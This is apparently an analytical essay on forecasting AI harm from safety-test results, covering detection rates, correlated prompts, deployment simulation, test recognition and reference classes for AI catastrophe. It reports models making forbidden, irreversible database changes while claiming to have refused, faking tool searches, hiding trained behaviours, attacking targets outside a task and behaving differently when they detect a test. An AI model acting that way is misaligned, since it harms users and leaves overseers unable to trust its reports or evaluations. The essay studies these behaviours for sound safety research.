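Testers can find out how often a procedure succeeds against high-risk models by trying it on models with known faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 models they had trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0 per cent using the best of the extra tools. Its average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent on the group of models that was hardest to audit.

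If an audit never raised a false alarm, those detection rates would give likelihood ratios of 0.65, 0.42 and 0.78 for an audit that found nothing. A forecaster who started at even odds of a hidden fault would then lower the probability to 39, 30 or 44 per cent. The real evidence would be weaker, because the investigator had to name ten possible behaviours in every run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The investigator would have named ten behaviours for a harmless model too. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults created by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

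Repeating the audit helps less than the average detection rate of 35.5 per cent suggests, because some behaviours are much harder to detect than others. In ordinary conversation, the investigator found an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but found hostility to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on one model. If each run had a 35.5 per cent chance of detecting a behaviour, 16 runs would almost never all miss it. If the chance were one in 16, all 16 would miss it about 36 per cent of the time.

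### Prompts that fail together

All these calculations treat prompts as independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one idea. If a model handles one variation safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so they add little information. Statisticians measure this with the correlation $ρ$ between prompts in the same family. It is 0 if they are no more alike than prompts from different families, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With $m$ prompts per family, the design effect is

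design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per family with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample is about 29 per cent of the nominal one, or 153 for 520 prompts.

Using 153 in the formula would raise the upper bound from 0.57 to 1.9 per cent. Kaur warns that this is only a rough approximation and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies between families according to a Beta distribution. With the same family size and correlation, that model gives a bound of about 1.2 per cent. The rough method overcorrects here, but ignoring the correlation would still understate the bound by about half.

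Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, each rule generated about 45 questions. The correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.896 and the design effect was about 40, which left an effective sample of 127 to 133. Accounting for this widened the margin of error on a score of 75 per cent from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and none of the four closest comparisons between leading models remained statistically significant.

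Safety tests have the same problem, though perhaps to a lesser degree. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark they examined, including HarmBench. In four sets of adversarial prompts, which they ran on two small models, standard methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those factors, a test of 520 prompts would have an effective sample of 93 to 400. Correcting for the clusters can also change the estimated rate, because a large cluster no longer dominates the average. On one set, a model's estimated rate fell from 31 to about 26 per cent.

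Repeated tries at the same prompt are correlated too. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models tried each prompt three times and failed on 14.4 per cent of tries on average. If every try had carried the same risk, about 63 per cent of prompt-model pairs would have had no failures. The actual share was 81.7 per cent, because a small number of pairs accounted for most of the failures.

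An agent's failures can also be concentrated in one scenario. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which an automated auditor tested each kind of misbehaviour twenty times across several scenarios. One model's rate of 0.3 for unauthorised persistence came entirely from a single scenario. More runs of the same scenarios would measure that weakness more precisely but provide little evidence about how many other situations might trigger it.

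### How much evidence is enough

The likelihood ratio that a clean result must reach depends on the prior odds and on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be $L$ times as costly as needlessly delaying a safe one. Release is then the better choice if the odds of high risk are no more than 1 to $L$. By Bayes' rule, the test must therefore achieve

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

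With even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less. According to Kaur's table, that takes 915 clean prompts if the high-risk failure rate is 1 per cent, but 92,097 if it is 0.01 per cent. With prior odds of 1 to 9, as in the running example, a ratio of 0.09 is enough, and the required numbers of prompts fall by almost half. The choice of reference class supplies the prior odds, so it can change how large a test a regulator should demand.

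Forecasters should leave the severity of a harm for the decision-maker to weigh. A forecaster who thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of serious harm should report 3 per cent even if the harm would be catastrophic, so that severity isn't counted once in the forecast and again in the decision. Winkler and colleagues similarly advise analysts to be candid instead of conservative.

Kaur acknowledges the limits of these calculations. The mathematics is elementary, and the bound for zero failures was in the medical literature by 1983. Kaur assumed the failure rates in the examples because published estimates for leading models are scarce. The chance that a red-team exercise succeeds against a low-risk model is especially hard to estimate, since testers would need a model they already knew to be acceptable. Skilled testers who adapt their methods might also find rare failures more efficiently than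 the formulas for fixed prompts imply. The broad conclusion is that tests of a few hundred prompts are informative about failure rates near 1 per cent and nearly useless at 0.01 per cent. This holds regardless of the exact assumptions, provided the developer is as willing to publish a bad result as a good one.

### Damage on some runs but not others

Small samples are an especially serious problem in tests of agents, because testers often run each task only once or a few times. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how much a single run can miss. Nine models worked on 20 customer-service and IT tasks in a simulated company, for 2,128 runs in total. A program compared the company's database before and after each run. It recorded damage if the agent had made an unauthorised change that nobody could properly undo, such as deleting records or making a change without the required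 committee approval.

Models from all six families in the study caused damage, but no model did so on every run of a task. The highest rate was 12 runs in 16. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the main set, a single run caused no damage 80 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 57.5 per cent in a separate set of five combinations, which Khurdi considers too small to confirm the result.

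Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on only one task, in five of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run of the task would show no damage 84 per cent of the time. If a forecaster thought it equally likely that the task was perfectly safe or that it had this damage rate, one clean run would lower the probability of a problem only from 50 to 46 per cent. It would take 18 runs to reduce the chance of missing the problem to below 5 per cent. Because the estimate rests on only five damaging runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 5 per cent, and about 55 runs would then be needed.

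Running each task once is better for detecting that a model has some problem than for finding which tasks trigger it. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, caused damage on seven of the 20 tasks. If each of those seven had a 20 per cent chance of damage per run, running all 20 tasks once would reveal damage on at least one task 79 per cent of the time.

Khurdi concludes that tests before release cannot certify an agent and that safeguards must check each risky action as it happens. The data support this for single runs, but the same calculations show that enough repetition would expose the faults studied. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage on some runs and not others, so the results don't show how common such faults are in real use, and they don't rule out faults that appear every time. None of the five damaging combinations in the separate set failed on every run, but by the exact binomial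 bound, up to 45 per cent of such combinations could still do so.

The study also found unsafe runs that looked safe. On the task that required a committee's approval, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused. A judge that read only the transcript would have recorded 12 safe refusals. Other models didn't show this pattern consistently. The simulator's own checks also recorded 18 of 20 damaging runs by the three models in the separate set as successes, because the checks covered only the parts of the database that the task was meant to change.

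## Does a failure rate from tests predict the rate in real use?

An attack success rate describes what happens once somebody has attacked a model. To forecast harm in real use, a forecaster also needs to know how often people attack. If only attacks cause harm, then

share of conversations that end in harm = share that are attacks × success rate of those attacks

Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, one in 100,000 is an attack, and 2 per cent of attacks succeed. That makes 1,000 attacks and 20 successes a day, or one success in every five million conversations.

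*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a simpler formula that multiplies the failure rate in a test by the total number of queries. In the invented case, it would predict two million failures a day. That is 100,000 times too many, because only one conversation in 100,000 is an attack.

Ordinary conversations can go wrong too. If one in ten million did, that would add ten harmful conversations a day, half as many as the attacks cause. A test made up of attacks would not detect these failures.

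### How many attacks, and how they change

In the running example, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate was 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, or 12 to 31 successful attacks a day. An outsider's estimate of how many conversations are attacks will usually be much rougher. If that estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the range is 2 to 200 successful attacks a day.

The attack share is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, which is 1 unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the success rate is uncertain by about 0.2 units. If these errors are independent, the error in the product of the two quantities is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is 1.02 units, or a factor of about 10.5. Measuring the success rate perfectly would reduce that only to a factor of 10, so a forecaster would learn far more from even a rough count of attacks.

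The two factors also affect each other, because attackers respond to failure. Suppose the 1,000 daily attacks come from 20 people who each keep trying until they succeed, which takes 50 tries on average. If the developer halves the success rate to 1 per cent, each person needs 100 tries on average, so there are 2,000 attacks a day and still 20 successes. If everyone instead gives up after 50 failed tries, the share of people who succeed falls from 64 to 39 per cent, a smaller improvement than the halving that the test would show.

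Attackers also drop methods that fail and share the ones that work, so the success rate of real attacks can climb well above the rate in a fixed test. If a method that works half the time replaced the old ones, the same 1,000 attacks would produce 500 successes. But a model that nearly always refuses may discourage people from trying. A forecaster who treats the number of attacks and their success rate as constants will miss these effects.

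### Hard prompts and ordinary ones

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model failed on about 18 per cent of deliberately difficult harassment prompts. OpenAI estimated that, before counting any other safeguards, the model would produce harassing content in 0.056 per cent of turns in conversations representative of normal use. The failure rate on the difficult prompts is about 320 times the estimated rate in normal use.

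A forecaster might hope to divide every test result by 320. Data from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, show why that would fail. The team, from OpenAI, compared GPT-5.4's results on the company's Challenging Prompts test with the rates at which an AI grader flagged the model's responses to real ChatGPT users:

| Category | Failures in the test | Failures per 100,000 real responses | Test rate ÷ real rate |
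|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

In the test, GPT-5.4 failed two and a half times as often on violence as on sexual content, but in real use failures on sexual content were eight times as common as failures on violence. In two categories it had no failures in the test but still failed in real use. The ratio between the test rate and the real rate can also change between models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the test failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

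Public benchmark prompts also differ greatly from ordinary queries. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Measured by meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. On measures that compare whole collections, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as from the real queries, so a forecaster who used both would not approximate ordinary use much better than with one.

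Those queries came from ordinary users, however. Designers of attack benchmarks want them to differ from ordinary use, so a benchmark could be unlike most conversations and still resemble what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

Kaur also describes a hypothetical model that fails only on one kind of prompt, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. The model would probably pass the test and then fail almost constantly. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for a mix of prompts like the test's. To apply that bound to real use, a forecaster has to assume something about how the mix there relates to the mix in the test.

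The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains some evidence that good test results may not carry over to real use. It describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour afterwards, and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

### Replaying real conversations

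One remedy is to build the test from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do in a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model, keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest. The new model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model checks them for known kinds. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast of the new model's failure rate in real use. After release, the team runs the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

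The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results don't show how well the method works in those cases.

The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a search. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly and committed in advance to a scoring rule. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

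The headline result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in a new model in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), compared with 7 of 13 (54 per cent) for Challenging Prompts. There were 27 comparisons, covering nine categories of disallowed content over three launches, and the 13 cases are those in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Nine of the 13 were retrospective.

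That selection makes sense for judging the method, since large changes matter most and small ones may be noise. But nobody knows before a launch which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times (74 per cent) and the older test 16 times (59 per cent).

Much of the simulation's advantage in predicting direction comes from one category, extremism, and depends on how ties are scored. In all three extremism comparisons, Challenging Prompts recorded no failures for either model, so it predicted no change, and the team counted that as wrong. This is defensible, because a test that no model fails can't reveal an increase. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 correct predictions against 7 out of 10 for the large changes, and to 17 against 16 out of 24 overall.

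The simulation can also forecast the rate itself, which Challenging Prompts was not designed to do. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. That is accurate for most purposes, and much more accurate than any estimate a forecaster could get from the table above.

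### Where the simulation failed

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than a simpler one. The simplest forecast here is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did. Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than this for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support their prediction.

They tested the prediction on three versions of their forecasts. They registered the first on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. The second, from 20 April, followed an improvement to the simulation. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The third version corrects two errors that they found after seeing the outcomes. One correction strengthened their estimates from Challenging Prompts, and the other removed a copying mistake that had made the previous model's rate look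 like a worse guide than it was. In this table, *p* is the chance of an average score at least as favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good:

| Forecasts | Simulation against the previous rate | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | better in 11 of 20 categories, *p* = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| 20 April, before anyone saw the outcomes | better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
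| After corrections | better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly beat the previous rate. It clearly beat Challenging Prompts only in the forecasts that the team made after release, not in those it made before.

The results by category for GPT-5.4 are more encouraging than the average score. The simulation came closer to the real rate than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It was much closer for lying about tools, where the previous rate was 65 per 100,000, the simulation forecast 198 and the real rate was 207. It was further off for fabricated facts, where the previous rate was 268, the simulation forecast 127 and the real rate was 322. These two results nearly cancel out in the average score.

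Most of the remaining deficit comes from the largest error, on "calculator hacking". In this behaviour, a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Calculator hacking was also one of the method's successes, because an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before GPT-5.1 introduced it. But that test was retrospective, and detecting one fairly common behaviour is little evidence that an audit would find others.

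Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly. Differences between environments should be easier to fix than a change in users' behaviour. However, the four models were similar products released within about seven months, and a model with very different abilities might attract very different requests.

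Rates in real use also change over time. For a typical misbehaviour, the weekly rate varied more within a single model's time in use than the average rate varied between models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A forecaster should therefore say which weeks a forecast covers, since even a perfect estimate of the average could be far from the rate in a given week.

The most serious limit of deployment simulation is that it can miss rare events. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million, yet a company with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. The successful attacks in the invented case, at one in five million conversations, would be about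 as hard to find. Deployment simulation is therefore a good guide to common misbehaviour, but it is almost no help in forecasting rare catastrophes. For those, forecasters still need attack tests and an estimate of how often people attack.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Few forecasters have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their conversations. Each new model wrote its own final response to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time,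 compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This is probably the study's most useful result for outsiders, because they need only access to a model and a grader to use it. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended it to five OpenAI models and found that 95 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If a model misbehaves in 30 of 100,000 WildChat conversations, a real rate between 12 and 73 per 100,000 would be unsurprising, and the 95 per cent range runs from about 3 to 330. That range is wide, but a forecaster who has only a failure rate on difficult prompts could easily be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

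The forecasts were much worse for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of its conversations have only one or two user messages, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps graders recognise deception. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

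It isn't clear how well the method works for other companies' models, because Sheahan and Carroll could check real rates only for OpenAI's, and WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT. But they also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit for serious misalignment, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

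Such close agreement is surprising, since WildChat consists of everyday chat and Petri generates high-stakes scenarios. Everyday misbehaviour may reflect a model's tendency towards serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, common faults such as making things up may drive both rankings, which Sheahan and Carroll consider the more cautious reading. In that case, neither ranking would help much in forecasting catastrophic behaviour.

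### Tests that models can recognise

Another advantage of real conversations over invented tests is that models find them harder to identify as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In each of six groups of traditional tests, it labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the runs as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. It seems to have based most of these judgements on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

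The worst-case formula for categories shows how far such recognition could lower a published failure rate. In the running example, the published rate is 2 per cent. If the model recognised half of the prompts as tests and never failed on those, it must have failed on 4 per cent of the others. The published rate would also be 2 per cent if the model recognised 98 per cent of the prompts, never failed on those, and failed on all the others.

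The labelling experiment doesn't show that this happens. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it during the test, and may not act differently if it does. In 26.8 per cent of runs in a group of 15 tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Almost all of those runs came from one test. In the tests of coding, maths and research ability, it never mentioned this, although it could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked.

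Tests can also exaggerate the danger. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra points out that this may happen when a model is careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. The UK AI Security Institute ran into this difficulty when it gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated network. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, it often raised the possibility that the network was simulated. If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence about real use. The institute does not yet know whether that is so, and notes that in earlier security incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task.

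In one test by Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning contained references to being tested in 41 per cent of runs at one high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Given this awareness and the short time available, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment or misalignment, which in terms of Bayes' rule means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

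Comparisons between models may be more reliable than absolute rates. OpenAI simulated its staff using Astra on 54,218 coding tasks and found serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53 per cent. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks and Sol in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra's better record might therefore have come from detecting the simulation more often. But the reduction was 57 per cent when OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test. This is reassuring only to the extent that the models' written reasoning reveals what they have detected, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

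## Which past cases should supply the base rate?

A test result only multiplies the odds that a forecaster already holds, so the choice of past cases used to set those odds can matter more than the test. In the running example, the forecaster began with a 10 per cent chance that the model was high-risk, and the published failure rate lowered the forecast of serious harm from 2.9 to 2.0 per cent. With the same failure rate, the forecast would have been 1.1 per cent if 1 per cent of the past models had been high-risk, and 4.4 per cent if 30 per cent had been.

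### One model, many classes

Any AI model belongs to many reference classes. A new open-weight coding model from a small company is a language model, an open-weight model, a coding tool and a small company's product, and each of those groups may have a different rate of harm. The reference class problem is that these rates conflict and there is no general rule for choosing the right one. The logician John Venn discussed the problem in 1866, and philosophers have argued about it ever since.

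Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a puzzle about gatecrashers. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person who is both a former scout and a Canadian. The chance that he got in without paying is 99 per cent if he counts as a member of the crowd, 10 per cent as a scout and 33 per cent as a Canadian.

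The counts settle the question in this case. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If 11 people had paid, the counts would not have settled it. Looking at the raw counts behind conflicting base rates can help, because they sometimes rule out answers that the percentages allow.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every major interpretation of probability faces a version of the problem. That includes treating a probability as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency, which some people hope will avoid it. He proposed treating all probabilities as conditional, so that "10 per cent, given that he is a scout" and "33 per cent, given that he is Canadian" don't contradict each other. That removes the paradox, but a forecaster who has to give one number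 for Alfred must still choose what to condition on.

In practice, people choose a reference class based on what they think causes the outcome. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* uses the example of predicting how long Kim Jong Un will live. One class is North Korean men of his age. Another is his family, in which his brother died at 46 and his grandfather at 82. The class that seems most relevant is dictators of small nuclear powers who saw what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, but Kim is its only member. A demographer and a political scientist would start from different classes because they have different theories about what is likely to kill him.

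### The narrowest class with enough cases

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic advice, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. To estimate the chance that a particular dachshund has fleas, use the rate for dachshunds if you know it, and otherwise the rate for dogs. The advice makes sense because a narrower class leaves out cases that differ from the one in question. It also leaves out data. Here are invented figures for a forecaster who wants to know whether a new open-weight model will contribute to serious harm:

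| Reference class | Releases | Followed by serious harm | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 400 | 20 | 5% | 3.1 to 7.6% |
| Open-weight models | 40 | 4 | 10% | 2.8 to 23.7% |
| Open-weight models from this developer | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 52% |

The third class is the most similar to the new model, but the forecaster can learn almost nothing from it. The narrowest possible class contains only the new model itself, and its rate will be either 0 or 100 per cent.

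Reichenbach's word "reliable" leaves open how far to narrow the class. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* describes a more exact rule from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. Under this rule, a narrow class overrides a broad one unless the whole interval for the broad class lies inside the interval for the narrow one. In the table, the interval for all models (3.1 to 7.6 per cent) lies inside the interval for open-weight models (2.8 to 23.7 per cent), so the forecaster should use the rate for all models. If 12 of the 40 open-weight models had led to serious harm, their interval would have been 16.6 to 46.5 per cent, and the forecaster would have used the open-weight rate instead.

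Thorn argues that Kyburg's rule sometimes keeps the broad rate when it shouldn't. In the table, four harmful releases in 40 is some evidence that open-weight models are riskier, and the rule discards it. A forecaster can keep that evidence by using the broad class as a prior and the narrow class as data. Suppose the forecaster gives the 5 per cent rate the weight of 40 cases, which is equivalent to two harmful releases in 40. Adding the observed four in 40 gives six in 80, or 7.5 per cent. The weight of 40 is still a judgement about how similar open-weight models are to the rest, but this method makes it explicit.

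Reichenbach's advice gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. In Thorn's example, 60 per cent of small dogs live to twelve, and so do 40 per cent of boarhounds. A dachshund is both, so Reichenbach would make no forecast. Thorn thinks someone who knows nothing else can reasonably put its chance of living to twelve between 40 and 60 per cent. A later paper, *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, defends drawing conclusions in such cases more generally.

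That doesn't carry over to risk factors that compound. Suppose 5 per cent of all models lead to serious harm, compared with 10 per cent of open-weight models and 10 per cent of models that can run unsupervised for days. If the two features are independent among harmful models, and also among harmless ones, each roughly doubles the odds of serious harm, and the rate for models with both is about 19 per cent rather than 10.

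Narrow classes are also easy to rig. Thorn gives the example of a class made up of one particular dachshund and all the dachshunds that died before twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, but its rate of long life is close to zero only because almost all its members were chosen for having died young. "Technologies that people once feared and that turned out to be fine" and "warnings that experts ignored before a disaster" have the same flaw. Their definitions include the outcome, so their rates are not evidence about a case whose outcome is unknown.

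The legal essay *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* proposes choosing a reference class with the methods statisticians use to choose between models. Roughly, these methods favour a finer classification if it fits past data better, but penalise it for leaving fewer cases in each class. This works well for property prices because there are plenty of past sales. It can't help much when the outcome has never happened, because every way of classifying the past then fits equally well.

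### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when a forecaster has to make many predictions instead of one. An insurer or a hospital uses a statistical model that gives a probability for each person. The worry is that two such models could both fit the data and still disagree about a large share of people.

A model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for that class is close to the rate that actually occurred. For example, an AI company might have two models that predict which accounts will commit fraud. Both are consistent with the overall rate and with the rate in each country, but the first gives 6,000 of the accounts a 5 per cent chance of fraud and the second gives the same accounts 25 per cent. Those 6,000 accounts are also a reference class, and the company can check how many of them committed fraud. If 22 per cent did, the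 first model was off by 17 percentage points and the second by 3. Correcting both models for this group would make both more accurate.

The general argument works the same way. Let $ε$ be the largest disagreement the company will ignore, and suppose the two models differ by more than $ε$ on at least a share $ε$ of cases. Split those cases by which model gives the higher number. One of the two groups must contain at least $ε/2$ of all cases. Within that group the models' averages differ by more than $ε$, so at least one average is off by more than $ε/2$, whatever the true rate is. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score, the average squared gap between its predictions and the outcomes, by an amount proportional to $ε^3$. The score can't fall below zero, so after a limited number of corrections the two models must nearly agree on nearly every case.

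For models that start with a Brier score of 0.1 or less, Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 cases are enough to bring the predictions within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 per cent of cases. The figure leaves out constant factors, so it is only a rough guide. An AI company with millions of accounts could easily supply that many cases.

Someone forecasting a catastrophe gains much less. The procedure needs past outcomes to check against, including bad ones, and we don't have 34,000 past AI transitions to supply them. The tolerance is also too loose for rare events, because forecasts of 0.1 per cent and 4 per cent count as agreeing even though the second is forty times the first. To bring predictions within 0.1 percentage points on 99.9 per cent of cases, the same formula requires about 30 billion cases, or 3 billion if the Brier score starts at 0.001, as it might for an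 outcome that rare. Even then, the models may disagree about the remaining cases, which could well include the unusual one the forecaster cares about. Roth and Tolbert say clearly that they haven't solved the problem for a single prediction.

### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made a serious attempt to find base rates for the harm that superhuman AI might do. The document describes itself as rough and asks readers to treat its numbers as a starting point. These are some of its estimates of the chance of human extinction over 50 years:

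| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species (share of other species that they drove extinct) | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

The arithmetic mean risk for the highest class is more than a thousand times that for the lowest. Freitas-Groff gives most weight to the first two classes, whose estimates are furthest apart.

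There is nearly as much disagreement within the first class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, so counting humans alone gives a base rate of 50 per cent. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and the other seven have caused no known extinctions, so the average for a great ape is 6.25 per cent. Averaging over the 450 or so species of primate gives 0.11 per cent. All three figures use the same history, so choosing between them means deciding whether a superhuman AI is more like a human or more like a typical ape or monkey, which is close to the question the forecaster wanted the base rate to answer.

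Freitas-Groff also asks what share of the world's resources a newly intelligent species takes over. The arithmetic mean is 5.99 per cent, more than 400 times the geometric mean of 0.0141 per cent. Both figures are shares of resources, not probabilities, so it would be a mistake to read the first as a 6 per cent chance that AI takes over the world.

The estimates for past inventions are also sensitive to how inventions are counted. No invention has wiped out humanity, so Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta prior with both parameters at 0.5. After $n$ inventions without extinction, the expected extinction rate per invention is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). A historian who divides technology into seven broad threats gets about 6 per cent, while one who lists 80 separate inventions gets about 0.6 per cent. Freitas-Groff, whose own estimates run from 0.61 to 6.33 per cent, acknowledges that deciding which inventions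 count is subjective.

Averaged across all the classes, the 50-year risk of extinction is 3.75 per cent with arithmetic means and 0.03 per cent with geometric means. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk isn't so small that only a fanatic would worry about it, and that most classes don't support a chance of doom above one half. The second conclusion is much safer because it holds for either average. The first is less safe because, if the risk is 0.03 per cent, whether it deserves attention depends heavily on what other problems there are.

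### Are such numbers worth having?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, deducing it from a trusted theory, or appealing to a good track record. They find all three inadequate in this case.

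Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a uniquely correct reference class, and that the difference between AI extinction and other events is "a matter of degree, not kind". An insurer who switches between reasonable classes might change a driver's estimated accident risk by 20 per cent, which hardly matters. Choosing a class is harder for political events, and much harder still for AI extinction. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but object that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The thousandfold spread in Freitas-Groff's table is good evidence for their view.

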